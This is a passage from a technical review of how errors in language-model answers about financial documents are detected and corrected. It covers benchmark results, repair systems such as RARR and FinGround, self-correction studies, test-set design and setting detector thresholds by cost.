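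| Recompute a figure | the name of the figure and the period | 13.9% (Fin-o1-14B) |

The first score is the share of items for which a model's first 20 suggestions included at least one wrong tag. GPT-4o's score was only 9.1%, yet it classified 91.8% of the faults correctly when it was given their location. This is strong evidence that much of the difficulty is in finding the fault, although the two tasks involve different kinds of fault and so aren't directly comparable. In the second task, the model was also told that there was a fault, and guessing would get a third of the answers right if the three faults were equally common.

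The third task shows that a named figure can still be hard to check. The models knew which figure to recompute, but they had to work out the formula from long machine-readable files. They also had only 512 tokens for the whole response, which left little room to work through the calculation. Most failures were wrong calculations, but some models failed mainly because they did not produce the required format. Qwen3-32B scored zero on the first two tasks, probably for similar reasons. With a higher token limit and a calculator, the models would likely score much higher.

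Wang and colleagues took all of these errors from the results of a fixed program that applies XBRL US's public rules and had caught each one by testing a specific relationship. Someone with the right rule can find such an error with almost no effort, while a model without it has to search the whole filing. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot be used to measure how often models would flag a correct filing.

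### Which version of the claim holds

The evidence does not support the claim that finding an error is generally harder than giving the right answer. When a checker has a specific figure to check, along with the formula and inputs, checking the figure takes the same work as calculating it. Recent models also reject wrong answers to mathematics problems about as reliably as they solve the problems.

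There is good support for a narrower claim, that models find it harder to decide whether a whole document contains an error than to test one stated relationship in it. FinVerBench, FinED-Bench and FinAuditing all support this, though none compares the two tasks on exactly the same items or includes the strongest current models. The evidence that models overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right is more direct and includes recent models.

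The practical response is to replace the instruction "find any errors" with a list of specific checks, each with its formula, its inputs and a rule for missing lines. The checker should then name the checks in its verdict, as in "these 15 relationships hold, and four could not be tested". It should not conclude that "the accounts are correct", because no list of checks can establish that.

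## Correcting a wrong claim

After a detector flags a claim, a program or a person has to decide what to do with it. The table shows six options, each applied to the reply about Acme.

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback | Acme example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | cannot add an error to the claim | loses information | drop "debt stayed stable" |
| Mark it | keeps the claim and warns the reader | leaves the checking to the reader | "debt stayed stable [not verified]" |
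| Replace the figure by calculation | exact and repeatable | needs the formula and inputs | change 8.1% to 7.5% and 42.0% to 40.0% |
| Rewrite the words from evidence | works for claims without figures | the rewriter can make a new error | change "because demand was strong" to "because freight costs fell" |
| Regenerate the whole answer | keeps the sentences consistent with each other | can damage claims that were right | write a new reply and check it all again, including the correct $903 million |
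| Decline to answer | avoids an unsupported statement | the user learns nothing | if the user asked only about debt, reply that the income statement does not show it |

It makes sense to calculate the correct value when the inputs are available, rewrite the claim when a passage gives the correct answer, and mark or delete any other wrong claim. The checker should look for Acme's balance sheet before marking or deleting the debt claim. If it finds none, the corrected reply could be: "Revenue rose 7.5% to $903 million. Gross margin rose to 40.0% because freight costs fell. The income statement does not show debt."

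A survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that correcting and declining can both raise measured accuracy, but the number of claims in the denominator differs. Only one of the four claims in the original reply was right. Deleting the other three leaves one claim, while correcting the two percentages and deleting the remaining wrong claim leaves three. Both versions are 100% accurate, but the corrected one has three times as many correct claims. An evaluation of repair should therefore also measure how much correct information remains.

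### Research and revise

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, introduced a repair method that later systems, including FinGround, build on. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that cover everything in it that needs checking.
2. A web search runs for each question, and a ranking model keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract.
3. The language model works out what the answer and the extract each imply about the question. If they agree, it leaves the text alone.
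4. If they disagree, the model identifies the words at fault and rewrites them, changing as little as possible. The program rejects very large edits.

A checker should search with a neutral question, because a search for the claim itself can find a source that supports it and miss one that contradicts it. In one example, a search for the claim that California produces the most peaches found an article supporting it, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. A financial checker should therefore search for Acme's gross margin in 2025, not for "gross margin was 42.0%".

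Gao and colleagues scored each repair in two ways. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. Preservation measures how much of the original survives:

preservation = intent kept (1 or 0) × (1 − characters edited ÷ original length)

Attribution alone would reward an editor that replaced the answer with a copied web page, since the page supports itself.

RARR edited answers that PaLM, a Google model, gave to factual questions. It raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the intent of 90% of the answers. EFEC, an earlier editor, reached 48.3% but kept the intent of only 16%, often because it cut the answer to a single sentence. More than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits.

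Some of RARR's failures could affect any editor. It changed a programme's original channel from NBC to MeTV because it found a page advertising reruns. It also tended to keep claims it found no support for.

In another case it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. Similarly, if the Acme reply had added that growth beat a target of 8%, changing 8.1% to 7.5% would leave a false sentence behind. A repair program should recheck every claim that depends on a figure it has changed.

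### FinGround as a complete system

FinGround, the system that sorts financial claims into six types, combines retrieval, checking and repair. For each claim that its detector flags as contradicted or unverifiable, it finds the matching words in the answer and searches again if it needs more evidence. It then writes a replacement with a citation to a page or table cell. If three or more claims need repair, it regenerates the whole answer. A separate mode for high-stakes uses removes flagged claims instead of rewriting them.

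Guo and colleagues compared their detector with other methods on their own set of financial answers. Self-RAG and CRAG assess the passages they retrieve while answering.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Vectara's classifier | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| CRAG | 80.6% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| Self-RAG | 81.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
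| FinGround, 8 billion parameters | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o, which trained FinGround's detector | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

The paper is unclear about who labelled these answers. In one passage the reference labels come from three finance experts, and in another they come from GPT-4o. Labels from GPT-4o would favour FinGround, which learned from GPT-4o, but probably not by much, because FinGround still scored 90.8% against experts' independent labels on 200 examples. The other detectors had no financial training in this comparison. When Guo and colleagues adapted two of them to finance, FinGround's lead over each shrank to 10–12 points.

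The next table covers the whole FinGround system on three sets of financial questions. Hallucinated claims in the table include unverifiable ones. The last three rows each show a version of FinGround with one part changed.

| System | Hallucinated claims: FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench | Correct answers: FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 18.6% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 73.4% | 77.1% | 65.2% |
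| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 75.1% | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| Without claim types | 7.2% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Without table retrieval | 5.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Removing claims instead of rewriting | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.4% |

FinGround cut the average hallucination rate from 18.7% to 4.1%, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. An answer can be wrong even if the evidence supports every claim in it. For example, if a user asks for Acme's 2025 revenue and the model correctly states that 2024 revenue was $840 million, a claim checker will find no error.

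Removing flagged claims gave the same hallucination rates as rewriting them, but accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower. The benefit of rewriting is therefore that more questions get an answer. The identical rates are slightly odd, because rewriting introduces some new errors.

Part of FinGround's advantage comes from finding better evidence. To separate this from the effect of checking, Guo and colleagues gave the other systems FinGround's retrieval on FinQA:

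| System | Hallucinated, own retrieval | Hallucinated, FinGround's retrieval | Correct, own retrieval | Correct, FinGround's retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 18.6% | 11.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| Self-RAG | 22.1% | 13.7% | 70.8% | 73.5% |
| CRAG | 23.8% | 14.9% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.6% | 75.1% | 75.1% |

Better evidence alone cut the other systems' hallucination rates by 37–39%. Even then, FinGround's rate was 68–76% lower than theirs. With the same evidence, GPT-4o answered slightly more questions correctly than FinGround, but the difference was within the margin of error. This test therefore supports using FinGround to remove unsupported claims, but not to increase the number of correct answers.

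Guo and colleagues do not say which model judged the claims in these end-to-end tests. If it was FinGround's own detector, the 3.6% figure excludes any errors the detector missed.

The answering models and many of the labels date from the GPT-4o generation, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The detector's F1 fell by three to four points on answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were not in its training data.

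In the trial mentioned earlier, 24 analysts at one firm put 1,847 queries to FinGround over four weeks. The paper gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but the denominator is unclear, because the 27 missed errors are 1.5% of 1,847 and would be 3.8% of about 710. Analysts could also report only the misses they noticed. More usefully, they commented that they most valued explanations that showed the source's figure next to the answer's, and that they preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph.

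### How repair adds errors

Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found that 4.1% contained a new error. In one, the original answer gave the rise in a company's operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but a calculator would have given the correct figure of 1.1.

The risk grows with the number of repairs. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one new error in n rewrites is:

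1 − (1 − 0.041)ⁿ

This gives 8% for two rewrites and 19% for five. The measured rates were 7.9% for answers with two rewrites and 14.3% for those with three or more. Regenerating the whole answer lowered the 14.3% rate to 8.6%, but there were only about 30 such answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

Calculated figures are the riskiest to rewrite as text. When Guo and colleagues applied RARR's method to all claims regardless of type, 34% of the rewritten computational claims contained new errors.

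*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how repair goes wrong, because people checked every claim that the detector flagged in the original answers. GPT-5.4 first answered 160 questions from memory. The detector, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the detector rejected, for up to three rounds. The study ran each of four retrieval set-ups three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

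Only 284 of the 606 flags marked real errors. In another 235 cases the guidelines supported the claim and the checker was wrong. The remaining claims followed another source or another version of the guidelines. After grouping repeated flags of the same claim, Masimov and colleagues traced what happened to each:

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
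| Became weaker or vaguer | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong through rewriting | 4 | 15 |
| Stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs | 2 | 5 |

The repair loop fixed 64% of the real errors but introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims that had been wrongly flagged. A false alarm that triggers a rewrite can make a correct answer wrong, instead of only wasting the time of a reader who sees the claim marked. The checker still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

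The study's headline result is that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this counts only errors the checker was still flagging. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims and found errors that imply a rate of about 3.2% among all accepted claims. That is roughly 450 wrong claims, far more than the 49 behind the 1.7% figure.

Judging each flagged claim a second time before rewriting it would prevent some harmful rewrites. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the flagged claims again, and it would not have flagged 45% of the cases in which rewriting caused harm. But it also failed to confirm 18% of the real errors. A system could therefore rewrite a claim only when two judges reject it, and mark the claim when they disagree.

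Another safeguard is to prompt the model to look for a concrete reason to suspect a particular kind of error, as *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) does for financial questions. Each kind of error has its own local repair. For example, if a value belongs to the wrong period, the model traces it to its row, column and passage and replaces only the faulty link.

### Training a model to edit

A small model can learn to find and repair errors in one step. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) inserted errors into correct answers about company reports and trained four models to correct them. Each model marks the wrong words, names the type of error and supplies a replacement. In one example, the model has to change a bond's due date from August 2008 back to September 2018 and mark an invented sentence about the use of the proceeds as unverifiable.

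Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best of the four. The detection column gives F1 for deciding whether a passage contains an error. The other columns give the factual accuracy of the edited text according to three judges.

| Editor | Detection F1 | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | o3-mini as judge | Llama Scout as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 77.8% | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |
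| Phi-4-mini, trained | 88.3% | 78.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4, trained | 97.5% | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| o3, prompted | 90.3% | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |

Phi-4 detected errors better than OpenAI's o3, but two of the three judges rated o3's edits higher. GPT-4.1 mini detected many errors and repaired almost none, so a good detection score does not guarantee good repairs. Phi-4 had an advantage because the test errors came from the same procedure as its training examples, and errors that models make on their own may look different.

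Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, reach a stronger conclusion from their benchmark, FinReasoning. They inserted one to three errors into long Chinese financial texts and asked 19 models to locate each error, explain it and correct it. They conclude that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them, because explanation scores were 10 to 24 points higher than correction scores. The averages by type of score give a different picture:

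| Type of error | Locating it (F1) | Explanation: text similarity | Correction: text similarity | Explanation: model judge | Correction: model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 20.6 | 66.0 | 36.7 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Fact | 40.0 | 64.8 | 52.8 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 21.5 | 61.9 | 26.4 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

The gap comes from the similarity scores, which measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference text and can be low for a valid correction that uses different words. The model judge rated explanations and corrections almost equally. The low scores for locating errors are clearer evidence of a weakness, consistent with the earlier evidence that models have trouble finding unflagged errors in a document.

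### Asking a model to correct itself

Asking the model to review its own answer without any new evidence takes fewer resources. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model's review corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. In the logic puzzles, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The expert questions are multiple choice.

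| Model | Puzzles: fixed | Puzzles: spoiled | Expert questions: fixed | Expert questions: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

The review worked well on the puzzles, where a model can test its answer against each condition. On the expert questions, the net gains were small, and the review also changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of these questions correctly, then changed about three-quarters of those answers to wrong ones. It improved overall only because it had many more wrong answers to correct.

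Other studies disagree about how much self-correction helps. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside sources, though results were steadier with them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fixed 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, fixed 26.8%. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so it corrected about five.

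For financial answers, the puzzle result suggests that a model can usefully recheck a sum when it has the inputs, although a program does this more reliably. Reviewing its answer gives the model no new way to check a figure it recalled from memory. If it changes such a figure, a checker should treat the new one as unverified too.

### Letting code fill in the figures

A system can prevent many wrong figures by never letting the model write them. For Acme, the model could write this template:

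Revenue rose [growth in revenue, 2024 to 2025] to [revenue, 2025].

A program looks up 840 and 903, calculates the growth and prints "Revenue rose 7.5% to $903 million." In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write similar references to table fields inside ordinary text, so readers could trace each figure to its source.

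*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) moves the check to when the answer is displayed. The model attaches a record's identifier to each number it writes, and the display program compares the number with that record. The program marks a match as verified, warns the reader about a mismatch, and leaves a number without an identifier unmarked. The model cannot fake the mark by writing "verified", because only the display program can add it. The rules can also accept an approximate figure if the text includes a word such as "about", which would avoid some of FinGround's false alarms on hedged language.

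A verified mark shows only that the number matches the record. If the model wrote "revenue was $361 million" and attached the record for gross profit, the number would still get the mark, so the display program should show the record's name and period beside the figure.

Code can also handle longer calculations. *CIFQA* (Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about fixed-term bank deposits. A language model extracts the amount, dates and type of payout, and fixed code looks up the interest rate and does the arithmetic. The models used for comparison received the formulas and rate tables in the prompt and answered through their ordinary chat interfaces.

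| System | Correct on 101 calculations |
|---|---|
| CIFQA with Llama Scout | 95.5% |
| CIFQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3% |
| CIFQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 45.0% |

Parekh and colleagues conclude that design matters more than model size, but in their own results, changing only the language model moved accuracy from 68.8% to 95.5%. The benchmark is small, and its creators wrote code for exactly these deposit rules. On 25 questions about bank policy, where code helps less, CIFQA scored 72% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 100%.

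Once code does the arithmetic, most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong data or the wrong formula. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), a system that combined generated code with better retrieval cut arithmetic errors on FinQA from 208 to 25. Errors on questions that needed several tables barely changed, from 76 to 77.

Which kind dominates depends on how much searching the task requires:

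- *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) examined 300 failures by agents that had to find data and build financial measures from it. In 87.7% the first error was in the data, such as a wrong table entry, period or unit. Formulas accounted for 8.6% and calculation for 2.6%.
- In *FinRetrieval* (2026), the best agent with access to a financial database made 46 errors. It used the wrong period in 63% of them and the wrong data series in 20%, for example gross production instead of net.
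- *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors on FinQA, where the model has much less to search. Only 9% came from retrieval and 7% from faulty questions or reference answers. The rest were mostly errors of logic, such as programs that calculated the wrong quantity.
- In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), 35 of 50 errors applied the wrong formula or contract rule, and 7 were arithmetic mistakes.

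When a model picks the wrong column or formula, doing the calculation in code makes the error look precise. If the model takes Acme's figures from the 2024 column, the program will correctly calculate 39.0% and print it as the gross margin for 2025. Printing the formula, row names and year beside the result can make these errors easier to spot, as in "40.0% = gross profit 361 ÷ revenue 903, fiscal 2025".

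## Testing a detector and choosing its threshold

A detector's published score may not predict well how it will perform on a company's own documents. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat each score as depending on both the detector and the test set. In one of their examples, the same marked words score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels cover characters, words, names or sentences. A team that wants to check answers about Acme's filings should therefore test the detector on those filings, using answers from the model the team plans to use.

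### Building the test set

1. Have the answering model answer realistic questions about many documents, and split the answers into claims.
2. Divide the documents into a tuning group and a test group, keeping all questions about one document together.
3. Have at least two people who understand accounts label a random sample of claims, without seeing the detector's verdicts.
4. Add injected errors of kinds that are too rare to collect.
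5. Choose the threshold on the tuning group, then score the detector once on the test group.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) notes that real errors are slow to collect because they are infrequent, vary between models and are expensive to label. An injected error has an exact label because the tester knows which figure changed, but it may not resemble the errors a model makes. It is therefore best to test on both kinds and report the results separately. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for mistakes in mathematical planning models, uses clean, injected and real cases. The real cases came from thirteen language models that each worked on the same 484 problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 results.

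The correct items in a test set matter as much as the errors, because they determine the false positive rate. They should include the kinds that cause false alarms, such as rounded figures, revised figures and subtotals with missing lines. Some documents should also be as long as those in real use. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.73 on texts under 1,000 characters and 0.50 on texts over 5,000 characters, a length that a 10-K far exceeds.

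Many test sets contain several questions about each document or several answers to each prompt. TAT-QA has 1,138 usable questions about 278 documents in Wang's study, and RAGTruth has 17,790 answers to 2,965 prompts, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). Splitting such a set at random puts answers about the same passage on both sides of the split, which raised Wang's scores slightly.

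If 5% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 errors. A team can find more by labelling every claim that the detector flags, but must then weight the results. Suppose it finds 45 errors among the flagged claims, then labels a random tenth of the unflagged claims and finds 2 more. Those 2 represent about 20, so the detector's recall is about 45 out of 65 (69%), not 45 out of 47 (96%).

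### Checking the labels

Raw agreement between labellers is misleading when errors are rare. Two people who each mark 5% of claims as wrong at random will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two people agree on 94% of claims, kappa is only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

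Chen and colleagues built a test set called TRIVIA+ from 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, but when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For part of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and two or four more joined if they disagreed. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of kappa for three labellers, was 0.46. The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* reached 0.80 on 200 short answers, which are easier to judge.

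Published labels contain mistakes too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking test sets. They used models to pick out 344 suspicious items, then inspected those by hand, taking about four minutes on each. They found that 6.7% of all the items were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of rounding, such as "1,000" for 1,000.3, so a team should write down its tolerance before labelling starts.

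When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, the small checker MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. The cleaning may have favoured large models, because Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where at least one large model disagreed with the original label.

RAGTruth has similar problems. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports 1,546 cases in which refined labels differ from the originals. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no errors. About a quarter of the newly marked passages were numerical or logical errors. In one, the source described 100 sick people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Under the old labels, catching an error that the annotators had missed would count as a false alarm. It is therefore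 worth having someone reread a sample of the apparent false alarms and a sample of the claims that passed.

### What inflates a score

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Injected figures look odd | round them like the rest of the document |
| Wording or length gives errors away | score a simple program that uses only wording or length |
| The labels come from the model being tested | have people label the test group |
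| The model saw the documents in training | use filings published after its training ended |
| Better retrieval makes the detector look better | give every detector the same passages |
| The tester chose the threshold on the test items | choose it on separate documents |

Odd-looking figures raised Claude Sonnet 4's recall in FinVerBench, as described earlier.

Errors that a model writes on request can also be easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on instruction, and on two sets of errors from ordinary use. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

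| Detector | HaluEval (errors on request) | RAGTruth (real errors) | TRIVIA+ (real errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral model | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 |
| Prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect only on deliberately written errors, even though it was trained on examples from each set. The prompted judge's score hardly changed across sets. The sets also differ in subject and length, so the source of the errors may not explain all of the fine-tuned detector's drop in score.

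Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how much wording alone could explain detectors' scores. On four test sets that put the answers in the prompt, a simple comparison of wording explained 81% of the variation in AUROC across detectors and test sets, compared with 8% on two sets of freely written answers. They use a rule that other evaluators could easily adopt, treating a high score as suspect unless it beats the wording comparison by more than 0.05.

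Answer length can also inflate a detector's AUROC. In *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating the sentences in an answer four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts stayed the same. The labels in that test came from ROUGE, which penalises long answers.

The effect of using a model's own labels can be larger. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a judge's F1 was 0.93 against labels from a model with almost the same prompt, but 0.69 against human labels. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.66. The judge's lead over the detector was therefore 0.22 with the model's labels and 0.03 with human labels.

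It is harder to measure whether a detector saw the test material in training. A model that remembers a large company's revenue can spot an altered figure without reading the filing. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* recommends generating fresh test items to limit this problem. A team can also run the detector without the filing. If the detector still gives wrong claims higher error scores than right ones, it must be using memory or the claims' wording or length.

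Retrieval should be tested separately. In FinGround's own tests, rival systems' hallucination rates fell by more than a third when they received the same evidence as FinGround. A team should therefore run each detector once with passages chosen by a person and once with its normal search, then record why it missed each error. *R2VC* (2026) offers useful labels for the causes: failed search, insufficient evidence, misread evidence and badly set threshold.

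### Precision when errors are rare

The precision of a detector depends on how common errors are:

precision = (share wrong × recall) ÷ (share wrong × recall + share right × false positive rate)

The next table applies this to 1,000 claims and a detector with 90% recall and a 6% false positive rate.

| Claims that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
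| 20% | 180 | 48 | 79% | 20 |
| 5% | 45 | 57 | 44% | 5 |
| 1% | 9 | 59 | 13% | 1 |

When 5% of answers contain errors, more than half of the flags are false alarms. When 1% do, a reviewer finds one error in every seven or eight flags, and the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct. As answering models improve, reviewers using the same detector will therefore spend more of their time on false alarms.

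Chen and colleagues' prompted judge caught 87% of the errors in HaluEval and 86% in RAGTruth, and the published scores imply similar false positive rates of 24% and 21%. But its precision was 78% on HaluEval and only 48% on RAGTruth, because half of HaluEval's answers were wrong, compared with about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on scientific peer reviews with injected errors, then ran it on 1,161 human-written reviews. It caught all 20 errors that experts had found, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. If both figures are per review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms to find 20 errors, a precision of about 7%.

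### How many items a test needs

A small test leaves a wide range of possible error rates. The Wilson interval estimates that range from the observed rate p and the number of items n:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If the detector raises no false alarms, p is 0 and the upper limit becomes much simpler:

upper limit = z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

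For the 43 clean statements in FinVerBench, this gives 3.84 ÷ 46.84, or 8.2%, which is where the limit of about 8% mentioned earlier comes from. Tighter limits need many more clean items:

| Upper limit on the false positive rate | Clean items needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 73 |
| 2% | 189 |
| 1% | 381 |
| 0.5% | 765 |

The formula also applies to recall. Lin and colleagues' detector caught all 20 errors, but its true recall could be as low as 84%.

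Uncertainty about a detector's false positive rate can make its precision very uncertain. If a detector flags 6 of 100 correct claims, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. If 5% of claims are wrong and recall is 90%, precision could then be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. If the detector instead flags 57 of 950 correct claims, the observed rate is still 6%, but the interval narrows to between 4.7% and 7.7%.

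The Wilson interval assumes that the items are independent, but claims from the same filing are not, because one misread heading can cause several mistakes. Wang handles this by resampling whole documents, so that all questions about a filing stay together. Adding documents therefore helps more than adding questions about the same ones.

### Setting the threshold

Reviewing a claim is worthwhile if the expected loss from leaving it unchecked exceeds the cost of the review:

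chance the claim is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of a review

If reviewing a claim costs $5 and missing an error costs $200, a reviewer should check any claim with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong (5 ÷ 200). If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors in the claims they check, the threshold rises to 3.1%.

This rule works only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about one in ten of the claims scored 0.1 is wrong. Many detectors' scores are not. A simpler method is to try several cut-offs on the tuning group and add up the costs of each. This invented example has 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and assumes that reviewers catch every error they see.

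| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Claims to review | Errors missed | Total cost, $200 per missed error | Total cost, $1,000 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict | 60% | 2% | 49 | 20 | $4,245 | $20,245 |
| Middle | 90% | 6% | 102 | 5 | $1,510 | $5,510 |
| Loose | 98% | 30% | 334 | 1 | $1,870 | $2,670 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

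The middle cut-off is cheapest when a missed error costs $200, and the loose cut-off is cheapest when it costs $1,000. Choosing by F1 would lead to the strict cut-off in both cases, because F1 doesn't account for these costs.

Reviewers may not have time for the cheapest option, which requires 102 reviews and takes almost seven hours at four minutes each. A team with four hours can check only 60 claims, so it should raise the cut-off until the detector flags 60. The table also shows the value of more review time, since moving from the strict cut-off to the middle one adds 53 reviews, which cost $265 and prevent $3,000 of losses.

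When reviewers start with the most suspicious answers, each further check is usually less likely to find an error. Among the answers that Wang's Qwen model gave consistently, about 23% were wrong. Reviewing the 5% of these answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would catch only 17% of the errors, but 79% of the checks would find one. Reviewing the top 30% would catch 60% of the errors, and 45% of the checks would find one.

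Claims also differ in importance. A 10% chance of an error that would cost $5,000 is an expected loss of $500, so it deserves attention before a 50% chance of one that would cost $100.

### Ordering the checks

Cheap exact checks should run first, because every claim they settle is one that slower checks can skip:

1. Rules for formats and units catch missing numbers and impossible dates.
2. Table lookup and recomputation settle figures whose formula and inputs are known.
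3. A model judge compares the remaining claims with retrieved passages.
4. A second judge or an uncertainty score helps rank the doubtful claims.
5. A person reviews the claims at the top of that ranking.

Suppose a rule costs $0.10 per 1,000 claims and settles 40% of them, while a judge costs $10 per 1,000 and settles 90%. Running the rule first costs $6.10 per 1,000 claims, because the judge checks only the remaining 600. Running the judge first costs $10.01. If checks are equally trustworthy and work independently, it is cheapest to run them in order of cost divided by the share of claims settled, starting with the lowest.

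A check should decide whether a claim is right only if the check is reliable. In Tesseract Academy's test, 91% of the flags for errors in written-out calculations were correct, but fewer than half of the flags for figures missing from the evidence page were. The first check could reject an answer by itself, while the second should only send the answer for further review. Even a reliable check covers only what it tests. If a rule confirms a growth rate, a judge doesn't need to check the rate again but still needs to check the explanation for the growth.

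### Detectors that miss the same errors

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two detectors each have 80% recall and a 6% false positive rate, their false alarms are unrelated, and the system flags a claim if either detector does. On 1,000 claims with 50 errors:

| Set-up | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40 | 57 | 41% |
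| Two detectors with unrelated misses | 48 | 111 | 30% |
| Two detectors with the same misses | 40 | 111 | 26% |

In the last row, the second detector nearly doubles the false alarms and catches nothing new.

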